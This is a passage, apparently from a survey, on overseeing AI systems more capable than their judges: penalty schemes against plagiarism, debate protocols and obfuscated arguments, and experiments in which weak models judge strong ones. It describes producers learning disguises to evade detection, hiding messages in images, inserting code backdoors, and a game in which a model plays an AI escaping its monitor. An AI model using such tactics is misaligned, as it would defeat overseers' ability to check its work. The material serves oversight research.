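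P > g / (p − f)

Copying gains 0.3 in the running example, since a copy scores 0.9 and an original story 0.6:

| Chance of catching a copy (p) | Chance of a false alarm (f) | The penalty must exceed | Average reward for original work at that penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 300 | 0.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 600 | 0.3 |
| 0.1% | 0.09% | 3,000 | −2.1 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | No penalty is enough | – |

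The judge's false alarm rate here is only 0.09%, but that is almost as high as the rate at which it catches copies. The penalty has to be so large that an honest writer loses 2.1 points on average. A producer that can score zero by handing in nothing will then do so. With these scores, handing in nothing becomes the best choice once false alarms are more than two-thirds as common as real catches.

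One remedy proposed in the discussion under Saunders's post was to choose some obviously fine outputs and treat handing in nothing as if it were one of them. Handing in nothing would then carry the same risk of punishment as honest work. This would stop the producer from giving up, but the gap between p and f stays the same, so the penalty still has to be 3,000.

### Can training learn from a rare penalty?

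Even without false alarms, a 0.1% chance of a penalty of 300 is hard to learn from. On average, the producer will copy 1,000 times before its first punishment, and training rewards every copy until then. A commenter pointed out that the number of examples needed is about the variance of the reward divided by the square of the acceptable error. Here the variance is about 90, so estimating the average reward for copying to within 0.05 takes about 36,000 copies. If p is one in a billion, it takes 36 billion. The commenter's main worry was that at such odds no penalty would occur during training, so the producer would end up the same as without the scheme.

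Ordinary training methods also limit the effect of large penalties. Asghari and colleagues, for instance, cap the size of each update to the producer. If such a cap made a penalty of 300 count as only 10, the average penalty for copying would be 0.01, well below the 0.3 gained by copying.

A defender of the scheme replied that a sufficiently intelligent producer wouldn't need to experience the punishment. If it understood how the judge sets the rewards, it could work out that copying would lower its expected reward. The defender also suggested showing the producer made-up examples of plagiarism with their penalties. The commenter answered that a system trained by reinforcement learning gets its goals from the training, so the large punishments have to appear there somewhere. From made-up examples, the producer might learn only that those particular methods lead to punishment, which would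 do little to deter methods nobody has thought of. A third idea, only a sketch at the time, was to let the producer ask before acting whether a given hint would expose a given output. This might work, because the producer could learn the rule without first being caught.

Random checks also don't reduce the total work of judging. In the program with 10,000 places where a security hole could be, each place takes an hour to check. A judge that checks ten random places has a 0.1% chance of finding the hole. With the same gain of 0.3, it would need 36,000 flawed programs, or 360,000 hours of work, to measure the average reward to within 0.05. A judge that checks one place has a 0.01% chance and would need 360,000 programs, which also takes 360,000 hours. But random checks do reduce the work on each program, so a judge that could never spend 10,000 hours on one program can still create the right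 incentive, provided that training produces enough programs to learn from.

### Penalties that reward hiding

The formula treats the chance of detection, p, as fixed, but the producer can influence it. Sanchirico's *Detection Avoidance* criticizes the theory of law enforcement for largely ignoring offenders' efforts to evade detection. If the judge catches 0.1% of copies, a penalty of 400 deters copying because the expected penalty is 0.4 and the gain is only 0.3. If the producer finds a disguise that halves the chance of detection, the expected penalty falls to 0.2 and copying becomes worthwhile again. Training would tend to find such disguises because better-hidden copies are punished less often. The penalty therefore has to be large enough to deter copying even with the best disguise the producer can find, and developers don't know in advance what that is.

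Saunders noticed a related problem with a producer that isn't sure whether its output breaks the rules. Suppose it has to write a critical essay and might accidentally repeat a book it hasn't read. An essay on Shakespeare probably resembles something in the library because so much has been written about him, so the producer prefers to write about an obscure blog post, even if the user would value the Shakespeare essay more. More generally, it will favor outputs whose faults, if any, are hard to detect, which makes the judge's task harder.

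The natural fix is to set each penalty according to the fault's chance of detection. A copy with a 1% chance of detection would receive a penalty of 40, and one with a 0.1% chance would receive 400, so the average penalty would be 0.4 in both cases. But the judge rarely knows these probabilities. Saunders proposes using low estimates of them, which makes the penalties larger than necessary. This still deters a producer that knows it is breaking the rules, but it only partly fixes the excessive caution.

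Matching the penalties can also encourage blatant faults when false alarms are common. A commenter observed that a producer that expects punishment whatever it writes might choose the most blatant plagiarism possible, because easily detected faults carry the smallest penalties. The reply was that handing in nothing would be better still, and that blatant plagiarism is a much less serious problem than a fault nobody sees.

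### When the chance of a catch vanishes

In Christiano's oracle model with its 80-bit key, a judge that tries one random key has about a one in 10²⁴ chance of finding the right one. If cheating gains 0.9 in reward, it would take a penalty of about 10²⁴ to deter a producer that understood the rules and cared only about its expected reward. But if the judge checked a million cheats during training, the chance of even one penalty would be about one in 10¹⁸.

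For the cat pictures with encrypted messages, a hint would have to contain both the message and the random numbers used to encrypt it, so p is usually smaller still. If the producer uses a one-time pad, a random guess at the message and the pad is exactly as likely to fit a clean picture as one with a message, so p equals f. Both kinds of picture then lose the same amount in penalties on average, however large the penalties are, and the judge again has to score all cat pictures alike, as jessicat described.

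## Can a judge weaker than the producer be enough?

By asking the right questions, a judge can sometimes verify a claim that it could never have worked out or even perceived itself. For example, a color-blind person who sees no difference between a red ball and a green ball can test a stranger's claim that the colors differ. The color-blind person puts both balls behind their back, swaps them or not at random, shows them again and asks whether they have changed places. If the colors differ, the stranger can answer correctly every time. Otherwise the stranger has to guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

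The color-blind person still can't see the difference in color, but now has excellent evidence that it exists. The method works because the questioner already knows each answer, while the stranger can only get it by seeing color. The method can't rule out a difference, though, because a stranger who wanted to hide one could pretend to guess. A producer that hides messages in cat pictures would also pretend to guess, so questions alone wouldn't expose it.

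### From one prover to two

Computer scientists call this kind of exchange an interactive proof. In *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), Chen, Kalai and Xi describe it as a powerful but untrusted prover trying to convince a weak verifier, who should accept true statements and, with high probability, reject false ones. In 1992, Adi Shamir proved that a verifier limited to polynomial time can check answers to any problem in PSPACE this way. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way, however long it takes, such as finding perfect play in a board game with a limited number of turns.

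Shamir's theorem covers questions with exact mathematical definitions. But some questions, such as whether a contract protects its signatory, depend on human judgment, which nobody can write down as a formula. Theorists therefore treat human judgment as an oracle, like the black box in Christiano's model. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) that Shamir's theorem does not hold for computations that consult an oracle. Adding a second prover, who argues the other side, solves this problem.

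### How debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems on a zero-sum game between two debaters. Applied to oversight, the producer defends its output and a rival, which may be a copy of the same model, attacks it. They take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which debater gave the most true and useful information.

"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which the producer recommends Alaska for a vacation and the rival counters with Bali. The producer answers that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the rival answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge follows this single line of objections until neither side has anything to add, without ever seeing a full list of arguments for each place.

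The longer the debate, the harder the questions that the judge can settle, provided that both sides play perfectly:

| Statements in the debate | What a polynomial-time judge can settle | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | Questions it can answer alone | P |
| One | Whether a solution exists, by checking the one it receives | NP |
| Two | Whether some solution survives every objection | Σ₂P |
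| A number that grows polynomially with the question's length | Whether one side can always win the argument | PSPACE |

The second row is the familiar example of the factored number. Each further statement lets a debater object to the previous one. Irving and colleagues prove that for every problem in PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge reaches the right answer if the debaters are perfect. They treat this as an analogy, since they don't expect real models to solve everything in PSPACE.

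A debate about counting prime numbers shows how a large claim shrinks to a small one. Say the producer claims that there are seven primes between 1 and 16, when there are six. The rules require it to say how many lie in each half of the range, and the two counts have to add up. At least one of them must then be false, and the rival picks it:

| Range in dispute | Primes claimed | Producer's split | Half that the rival disputes |
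|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge only has to notice that 15 is 3 × 5. A debate about the primes up to about a trillion would take 40 splits instead of four and still end with a single number to check.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, gives an example in which the producer writes a large change to a program, and a rival says that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The producer traces the function step by step. When the rival disputes a step that calls a software library, the producer cites the library's documentation. The rival replies that the live system runs a different version of the library. The judge can look up the version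 number without understanding the rest of the program.

In *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues calculate how little a judge has to read. They represent a computation as a network of simple logic gates. The producer writes down the value at every gate, and the rival points to a value that doesn't follow from the gate's two inputs. The judge reads that gate's location, value and two inputs, which for a network of a billion gates come to about 33 bits, less than it takes to store five letters of text.

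### What debate assumes

Debate could help with informed oversight because the producer's rival may have information that the judge lacks. If the rival is a copy of the producer and recognizes the source of a disguised painting, it can name the source to win, and the judge only has to compare two pictures. Irving and colleagues also suggest letting each debater read the other's internal activity. In Christiano's oracle model, a rival that could do this might find the key that the producer used.

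The argument rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They regard it as something that experiments have to establish. It can fail in several ways:

- The rival may be unable to find the lie. In the prime debate, it has to know the correct count for every range. The theorem guarantees this by giving both debaters unlimited computing power.
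- The judge may get the last step wrong. People tend to accept arguments for things they already believe, and some final steps may involve concepts that the judge has never learned.
- Nobody may be able to show the decisive fact. Two debaters can't usefully argue about a coin toss that no one will reveal.
- Training may not reach perfect play. Two honest debaters might gradually forget how to expose lies, after which lying would pay again.

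Chen and colleagues add that the two systems must have equal abilities and that at least one must have a reason to be truthful. Using the same network for both makes their abilities equal, but that doesn't help with a lie that neither can locate.

### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe trying debate with people in all the roles. They found ways to handle most of the dishonest tactics. For example, a debater who made an ambiguous statement could later choose whichever meaning was convenient. Their remedy, cross-examination, is to save a copy of the debater at the moment of the statement and question the copy, which doesn't know how the debate continued. But they had no remedy for one tactic, the obfuscated argument.

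The number in the earlier example is a 2,000-digit product of two primes, and a quick test shows that it isn't prime. The producer nevertheless claims that it is, arguing that it has no factor below some number X and none above X. Both debaters know that at least one of these two claims is false. But if the rival could always tell which, it could keep narrowing the range until it had factored the number, which is practically impossible. So the rival has to guess. After thousands of splits, it will almost certainly end up disputing a range that contains no factor. The producer's last claim is then true, and the judge rules for the producer.

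The rival can respond by proving that the quick test is reliable. But the producer can then claim that this proof contains a mistake and that it doesn't know where. The two positions look alike to the judge, because each side offers a long argument and the other side says that the argument must be wrong but can't point to the error. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument will be correct, and so will almost every step it checks in the dishonest one.

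Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would defeat debate, because the two arguments are so different in kind that a judge might learn to distrust the second. They were more worried by debates about physics problems, such as one about an iceberg, where dishonest debaters could build arguments of this kind for every question studied. To build one, the debater finds a supporting claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong, argues for it, and repeats the process. If the answer is wrong, several of the claims will be false, but even the debater won't know which ones.

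Random checks help only if a false argument contains many errors. If a tenth of the steps are wrong, 22 random checks have a 90% chance of finding at least one error. A single wrong step among thousands is as hard to find as the security hole in the earlier example. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust only arguments that are short enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors, and they think no such argument exists for many important decisions.

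### Writing the whole argument out

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras gave the first reply, doubly-efficient debate. It requires that the judge and the honest debater need only limited computing power, even if the dishonest debater has no limit. The producer must write out its full reasoning in steps that a person could judge one at a time. The rival reads all of it and points to one bad step, and the judge examines only that step.

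Obfuscation fails here because the producer must write out every step of the argument in a form a person could assess. A rival that can predict human judgments can then go through the steps in order and find the bad one. If the reasoning takes T steps, the honest side has to do work proportional to about T · log T, but the number of human judgments stays the same however large T is. In the example of a long legal contract, human raters would see only a few sentences.

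People often disagree, so a second theorem covers judgments that vary from rater to rater. Suppose the producer is reviewing studies on caffeine and learning, and excludes one because it has an obvious flaw. The producer must estimate how likely a rater is to agree, say 75%. If the rival disputes the estimate, the judge polls raters, and the producer wins if roughly three-quarters of them agree. The theorem requires that small errors in such estimates can't add up to a large change in the conclusion. K measures this sensitivity, and K = 1 means that shifting every estimate by one percentage point changes the probability of the final answer by less than one point. The number of ratings needed grows with K². With K = 1, the formula in the published protocol gives about 20 million ratings of the disputed step, although a version that the researchers checked by computer uses different constants.

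A more serious limit is the length of the written argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a follow-up to the 2023 paper, considers a model that has learned efficient shortcuts in training. A shortcut may take a million steps while the version a person could follow takes a trillion, too many to write out. If the producer could write the short version and expand only the step that the rival disputes, the argument would take about two million steps in all. But the rival would then have to identify which of the unexpanded steps is false, which makes obfuscated arguments possible again.

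The follow-up suggests a defense that resembles the trick with the colored balls. The rival secretly multiplies two primes, gives the product to a fresh copy of the producer and asks which range contains a factor. If the copy falsely claims it can answer such questions, the rival can show that the claim is false, because the rival knows the factors. But this requires problems that are easy to create together with their solutions. For some puzzles, such as those that secure Bitcoin, creating a puzzle with a known solution is as hard as solving one. A commenter noted that the copy could also say "I don't know". The reply conceded that nobody had worked out when such an answer should count against the producer.

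### Asking the rival for probabilities

In prover-estimator debate, described in a 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, the rival no longer has to find the lie. The producer breaks its claim into subclaims, and the rival estimates the probability that each is true. The producer then picks a subclaim and says whether the rival's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim. The producer is rewarded for correctly identifying the direction of the rival's error and penalized otherwise.

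The 2,000-digit number has exactly one prime factor below its square root. Suppose the producer divides that range into ten parts and claims, for each part, that it contains no factor. The rival can't tell which claim is false, so it gives each a probability of 90%. If the producer picks a part at random and says 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, so on average it gains nothing. The producer also earns a starting reward if its original answer agrees with the rival's overall estimate. But the rival has run the quick test and knows the number isn't prime, so the producer gets almost nothing for claiming that it is.

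This rule could also let a dishonest rival discredit a true claim by lowering every probability a little. If a conclusion needs all ten subclaims and each has a 10% chance of being false, it is possible that exactly one is false in every case, so the conclusion never holds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ · ε chance. The argument that needs all ten subclaims has a ρ of 10. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug support it and the conclusion is only that a majority do, ρ is 4, however many studies there are.

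They prove two things about a debate with d rounds:

- An honest producer can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, provided that it has a stable argument and knows the answer to every subclaim.
- For any producer, there is a rival that needs only somewhat more computing power and holds the producer's average reward to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions it answers correctly.

A producer that always answers correctly therefore earns the most, and developers can tell from the average reward whether training has worked. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, the reward at stake is about 1/4,000, so the rival's estimates have to be very accurate. The bound on the rival's extra work also contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. The factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims and about a billion for ten. The theorem guarantees honesty on average over many questions,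 so a few answers may still be wrong. A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the first version's definition of stability.

A producer with only an unstable argument loses even when its claim is true. Like underrating the security patch, this is the less harmful kind of mistake.

### Rejecting arguments that are too delicate

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) simplified the rules. If the rival shows that the producer's argument is too sensitive to small errors, the producer loses at once. Otherwise, the rival picks a subclaim at random and the debate continues on that subclaim.

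Suppose the question is whether most of 99 published papers support some claim, and the producer says that 66 of them do. If the producer is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers support the claim, so at least 17 of the 66 don't. The rival has a better than one-in-four chance of finding one of these by checking one of the 66 at random, and ten random checks would find at least one about 95% of the time. If the producer says that exactly 50 papers support the claim, a single bad paper is enough to overturn the majority, and the rival would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The new rules treat such an answer as too sensitive.

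Li and colleagues show that this works for any way of combining subclaims. If each step of the argument has a sensitivity of at most ρ (the same quantity as in the stability condition), the rival has at least a one-in-ρ chance of picking a false subclaim in each round. Over d rounds, it has at least a one-in-ρ^d chance of ending on a false subclaim that the judge can check. Repeating the debate somewhat more than ρ^d times will therefore almost certainly expose the lie. With 99 subclaims per step, ρ = 4 and three rounds, ρ^d is 64, while searching the whole tree would mean looking at about 970,000 claims.

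The guarantee holds for every individual question, and honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does. In the earlier protocol, the rival's best strategy depended on the producer's, which is harder to train for. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can find the flaw with substantially fewer queries. Better rules therefore won't extend debate to more delicate arguments without some additional knowledge of how human judgments fit together.

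### One model instead of two

If an argument can survive a few errors, the judge may not need a second, competing prover. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no single-prover method works for every computation that relies on black-box judgments, because the result might depend on each of those judgments being right. They construct single-prover methods for robust computations, whose result stays the same if at most a fraction ε of the judgments are wrong. The number of judgments the judge has to check grows with 1/ε, so a computation that tolerates 10% errors needs about a tenth as many checks as one that tolerates 1%. They argue that robustness is a natural requirement, since people make mistakes and a result that one mistake could overturn means little.

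*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) tests a method of this kind in which the verifier restores the prover to a saved state before every query. On the largest problems, the verifier did less work than it would have needed to compute the result directly, but the prover did about 60 times as much. The test problems were simple majority votes, and the paper acknowledges that the verifier could have sampled the votes itself without the prover.

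In all of these models, the verifier carries out each check without error. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) considers a person who can make mistakes when checking. The person asks one language model for details and checks them one at a time, rejecting the claim at the first failed check and accepting it once enough checks have passed. More checks make it less likely that the person accepts a false claim, but more likely that they reject a true one by mistake.

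How well random checks work depends on how often a single check exposes a false claim. If a conference schedule has to meet 20 requirements, such as that no speaker is in two rooms at once, and it violates one, a randomly chosen check has a 5% chance of finding the violation. Random checks work better on a claim that one matrix (a table of numbers) is the product of two others. Multiplying both sides of the equation by a random list of zeros and ones exposes a wrong product at least half the time. For two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, this takes about three million multiplications, compared with a billion to recompute the product in the ordinary way.

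The table shows how many checks bring the risk of accepting a false claim below 5%, and how often a true claim would then pass if the person wrongly fails one check in 100:

| Task | Chance that one check exposes a false claim | Checks needed | Chance that a true claim passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule with 20 requirements | 5% | 59 | 55% |
| Product of two matrices | 50% | 5 | 95% |

For the schedule, the person would do better to check all 20 requirements once. Questioning a stronger system saves work only when a false claim leaves traces in many places, or when a check exists that reveals those traces. Zhang and colleagues don't say how to find such checks for other tasks. In their guarantees, they take each check's chance of exposing a false claim as given.

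### Knowledge that doesn't come in steps

None of these results covers knowledge that a model has absorbed from data and can't justify step by step. Barnes and Christiano distinguish knowledge gained by step-by-step reasoning, which debate checks, from knowledge gained by generalizing from many examples. For example, a model trained on millions of X-rays may be right nine times out of ten when it identifies a faint shadow as an early tumor, without having any chain of reasons that a layperson could follow. It could point to its track record, but that can mislead the judge, as with the change to the network's settings.

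Human experts have the same difficulty. Barnes and Christiano think an expert can be justifiably 90% confident in far more cases than the expert can prove to a layperson. The expert's confidence may depend on concepts that took years to learn, and an argument without those concepts may be much longer and organized differently. The expert might then be unable to find an error in the longer argument, even while knowing its conclusion is wrong.

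In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), Lechner, Pathak and colleagues argue that this missing kind of knowledge may be the more important one. Research on debate usually assumes that AI systems surpass people by computing more, but the hardest problems in classes like NP, let alone PSPACE, are probably out of reach for any physical computer. When an AI system seems to solve such problems, as AlphaFold does with protein structures, Lechner and colleagues think it has probably learned regularities in the cases that nature produces.

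Lechner and colleagues also point out that training may be unable to find a winning strategy even when one exists. In their model, the debaters have to learn how the judge decides from its verdicts, one debate at a time. The researchers construct problems that opposing debaters never learn to solve, although cooperating debaters solve them after a fixed number of mistakes. Cooperation, however, works only if both debaters want to find the truth.

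A few errors by the judge can also cause many more errors by the system learning from it. In ordinary online learning, where a system receives the correct answer after each attempt, each wrong answer in the feedback causes only about one extra mistake. Lechner and colleagues prove that in learning through debate, for any number d, there are problems on which the best learner makes d mistakes if the judge is always right, but at least on the order of d × k if the judge gets k debates wrong. With d = 20, a judge that errs in 50 of 10,000 debates could cause around 1,000 wrong answers. A weak judge therefore needs to be very reliable on the small questions that remain at the end of a debate.

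## What have experiments found about weaker and stronger judges?

The proofs about debate assume that the judge settles small questions reliably and that the debaters play well. Real models may not meet these assumptions, so researchers have run experiments in which one language model judges the work of a more capable one. A study that varied the capability gap found that judges succeed less often as the gap grows. A second strong model can partly offset this, but only for some judges.

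In an influential early study, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones and found that this could draw out abilities the strong models already had. The weak model supplied training labels but didn't score the strong model's own outputs, so the strong model had nothing to gain by looking good to it. Anthropic's *automated alignment researchers* describes a more recent study of the same problem and of whether language models can help research it.

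Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested weak models as judges of strong ones on mathematics, coding, logic and tasks with images. They compared debate with consultancy, in which one strong model argues for an answer unopposed. Experiments by Khan and colleagues had shown gains from debate when the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't see. Kenton and colleagues found smaller gains, or none, when the judge could see everything. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, take this as a sign that some of the earlier gains came from showing the judge evidence rather than from improving its checking.

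The judge lacks a different kind of knowledge in each setting. A judge that can't see the passage lacks an observation, which a debater can supply by quoting the passage. A judge that has all the material but can't work out what follows from it lacks a logical fact, which is harder to supply.

### What happens as the gap grows

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* had language models play games in which one side, the Guard, takes the judge's role and the other, the Houdini, tries to get past it. The researchers rated the players with Elo, the system used for chess. If the Guard's rating is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard's chance of winning is

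1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

A Guard has even odds against an opponent with the same rating, and wins one game in eleven against an opponent rated 400 points higher. Each model has two ratings per game, one for each role. The researchers measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two chatbots' answers. They acknowledge that these votes may partly reflect taste.

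They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is able enough to play, then rise steadily, then level off when the model can't play any better. A counting game roughly fit this pattern. Two players take turns raising a total by one to four, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who reaches 16 can always win, and once a model has worked out the full strategy, more ability doesn't help.

The four main games resemble oversight more closely:

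- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one secret killer by discussion and voting.
- In Debate, two models argue for different answers over three rounds, and the judge picks one.
- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini alters a program so that it still passes its tests but fails on an input that the Houdini has chosen. The Guard has to notice that something is wrong.
- In Wargames, the Houdini plays an AI system trying to escape from a company and the Guard plays its monitor. A third model narrates five simulated months and decides whether the escape worked.

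| Game | Guard's rating as its general ability rises | Houdini's rating as its general ability rises | Estimated Guard success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises | Rises less steeply | 13.5% |
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

At this gap, the judge in Debate does barely better than chance. Its estimated success rate is far higher than those for the other games because picking an answer at random would be right half the time in Debate, while random play almost never wins the others. The estimated success rates generally fall as the gap widens, and the one for Debate levels off near 50%.

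These percentages are calculated from lines fitted to the ratings, and they assume that the lines continue without leveling off. This assumption matters a great deal for Backdoor Code, where even the strongest Houdinis did little better than break even against the weakest Guards. The 10% figure therefore seems to depend on extending the lines beyond the models tested.

In the same game, stronger Houdinis won more often because more of their backdoors worked. Among working backdoors, the Guard was no more likely to miss those from stronger models. This is somewhat encouraging, but the models were only following an instruction to deceive. Training that rewarded undetected backdoors would favor whatever hid them best.

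### Chains of judges

The estimates in the table already allow for intermediate judges, as in ALBA, where each trusted model helps to oversee a somewhat stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step. Adding a step makes each step easier but creates another chance to fail.

Suppose the final producer is 1,000 points more able than the first judge, and each extra point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in either role. Suppose also that the game favors the judge, so that a judge has a 500-point advantage over an equally able producer. The paper's formula then gives:

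| Steps | Judge's chance at each step | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 72% | 38% |
| 5 | 85% | 44% |
| 10 | 91% | 39% |

Five steps are best here. If the game gave equally able judges no advantage, extra steps would lower the chance of success. With a gap of 400 points, one step would succeed 9% of the time and two steps 6%. Chains therefore help only where judging is easier than deceiving for models of equal ability. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, but in practice a fault in one judge could carry over to the next.

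### A critic for the judge

Elasky and colleagues asked whether debate makes a weak judge's verdicts more accurate for use as rewards. A strong model proposes an answer, and the same model, acting as critic, agrees or disagrees and explains why. A weaker model then decides whether the answer is correct. In the baseline, the strong model defends its own answer and there is no critic.

The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from colored grids. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer, so it had every relevant observation. Tests and answer grids hidden from the judge determined whether its verdict was right.

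The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies incorrect ones. If 70% of the answers are correct, a judge that approves everything is right 70% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 0.41, because it never identifies an incorrect one. The table gives the change in macro-F1 in points out of 100. It also shows how often, when it reached a correct verdict, the judge had done its own checking:

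| Task | Strong model (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Change with critic | Judge checks, without critic | Judge checks, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
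| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |

The two small changes are not significantly different from zero. The size of the capability gap doesn't explain the pattern. The first two pairs have almost the same gap (8.5 and 8.7 points), yet the critic helped one judge considerably and the other hardly at all.

Elasky and colleagues found two differences between the pairs where debate helped and those where it failed. Where debate helped, the critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge that saw only the answer, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. Where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize what each side had said. With only five pairs, this explanation is plausible but not established. The gain on the first pair also fell to 7.3 points under simpler instructions,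 which improved the baseline.

Most of the improvement came from the judge rejecting more wrong answers. In the three pairs that benefited, the critic cut the share of wrong answers that the judge approved by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right answers that the judge rejected stayed roughly the same. For training, approving fewer wrong answers is more valuable than rejecting fewer right ones, because a judge that overrates bad work rewards the AI system for producing it.

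Further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. In 94% to 99% of cases, judges that saw only the critic's first statement reached the same verdict as judges that saw the full debate. One good objection was enough on these tasks, although theorists value long debates because each exchange can narrow a dispute. Longer debates might still be needed for arguments too big to check at once, or to train the debaters.

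### Consultants who may change their minds

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, replace the contest between models with a conversation. Two strong models start with different answers. In each round, both look for the premise or step their disagreement depends on, and then each keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The judge then sees either an agreed answer or a narrower dispute.

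On three sets of expert-level questions, judges answered correctly 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after an ordinary debate in which neither side could switch. The largest gain in any condition was 27.5 points.

A calculation shows why this helps weak judges. Suppose one of the two starting answers is right, and the consultants end up agreeing on it in 50% of cases, agreeing on the wrong one in 20% and staying divided in 30%. A judge that accepts every agreement and otherwise guesses is right 65% of the time. After a debate, it would have to guess every time and be right 50% of the time. But a perfect judge would do worse with this method, at 80% instead of 100%, because it would accept the wrong agreements. With these numbers, the two methods are equally accurate for a judge that picks the right side of a dispute about 71% of the time.

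The judge's accuracy therefore comes mostly from the consultants. Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and say that a fundamentally dishonest model would defeat both their method and debate. If the consultants were rewarded for agreeing on an answer that the judge accepts, they could also learn to agree on whatever the judge finds plausible.

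### Critics weaker than the producer

A weaker model can also help without deciding anything. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, let a strong model answer a question, had a weaker one criticize the answer, and asked the strong model to revise it. A comment such as "check the boundary case" can be useful even if its author couldn't solve the problem. The table gives the percentage of questions solved in one attempt and in sixteen:

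| Test | Critic → strong model | One attempt, no critique | One attempt, critique | Sixteen attempts, no critique | Sixteen attempts, critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | Phi-4-mini → Phi-4 | 50.5 | 52.0 | 83.8 | 90.4 |
| Following instructions | Phi-4-mini → Phi-4 | 61.6 | 72.1 | 77.8 | 90.8 |
| Competition mathematics | Qwen3-1.7B → Qwen3-8B | 71.7 | 75.0 | 86.7 | 90.0 |

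On the mathematics test, the critic solved only 40% of the problems by itself in one attempt. But the test has 60 problems, so the gain from 71.7% to 75% is two problems. In the sixteen-attempt columns, a question counts as solved if any attempt is right, which assumes somebody can recognize the right one.

Some of the gain may come from the second attempt rather than the critique, since none of these comparisons lets the strong model revise its answer without one. Jin and colleagues also reused critiques that had previously turned a right answer into a wrong one. With sixteen attempts on the instruction-following test, the strong model still solved 88% with such critiques, compared with 77.8% without any. On the science questions, these critiques eliminated the whole gain, so the content of the critique mattered there.

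Jin and colleagues then used critiques to train the strong model. They kept a critique only if it was relevant and the model's revised answer was correct, and they trained the model to answer without the critique as it would answer with it. They report that the model improved from round to round. But checking the revised answer requires an answer key or a reliable judge, so the method doesn't yet show how to train a model on work that nobody can check.

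According to Jin and colleagues, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that strong models can meet a weak supervisor's standards on requests the supervisor understands while remaining misaligned on requests it doesn't. This result is closer to the informed oversight problem.

### A small judge with a formal checker

*FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge a program that does the logic. A language model breaks the user's request into small questions about what an AI agent did, and answers the ones a program can't answer directly from the record. It then writes the requirements in Dafny, a programming language for provable claims, and an automatic solver checks whether the answers satisfy them.

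In one example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800, with the hotel booking starting on the day the flight arrives. The agent books a $450 flight that lands on March 16 and a $300 hotel from March 15. The $750 total is within budget, but the solver rejects the booking because check-in is a day before arrival. A model reading the whole record might easily overlook the date mismatch.

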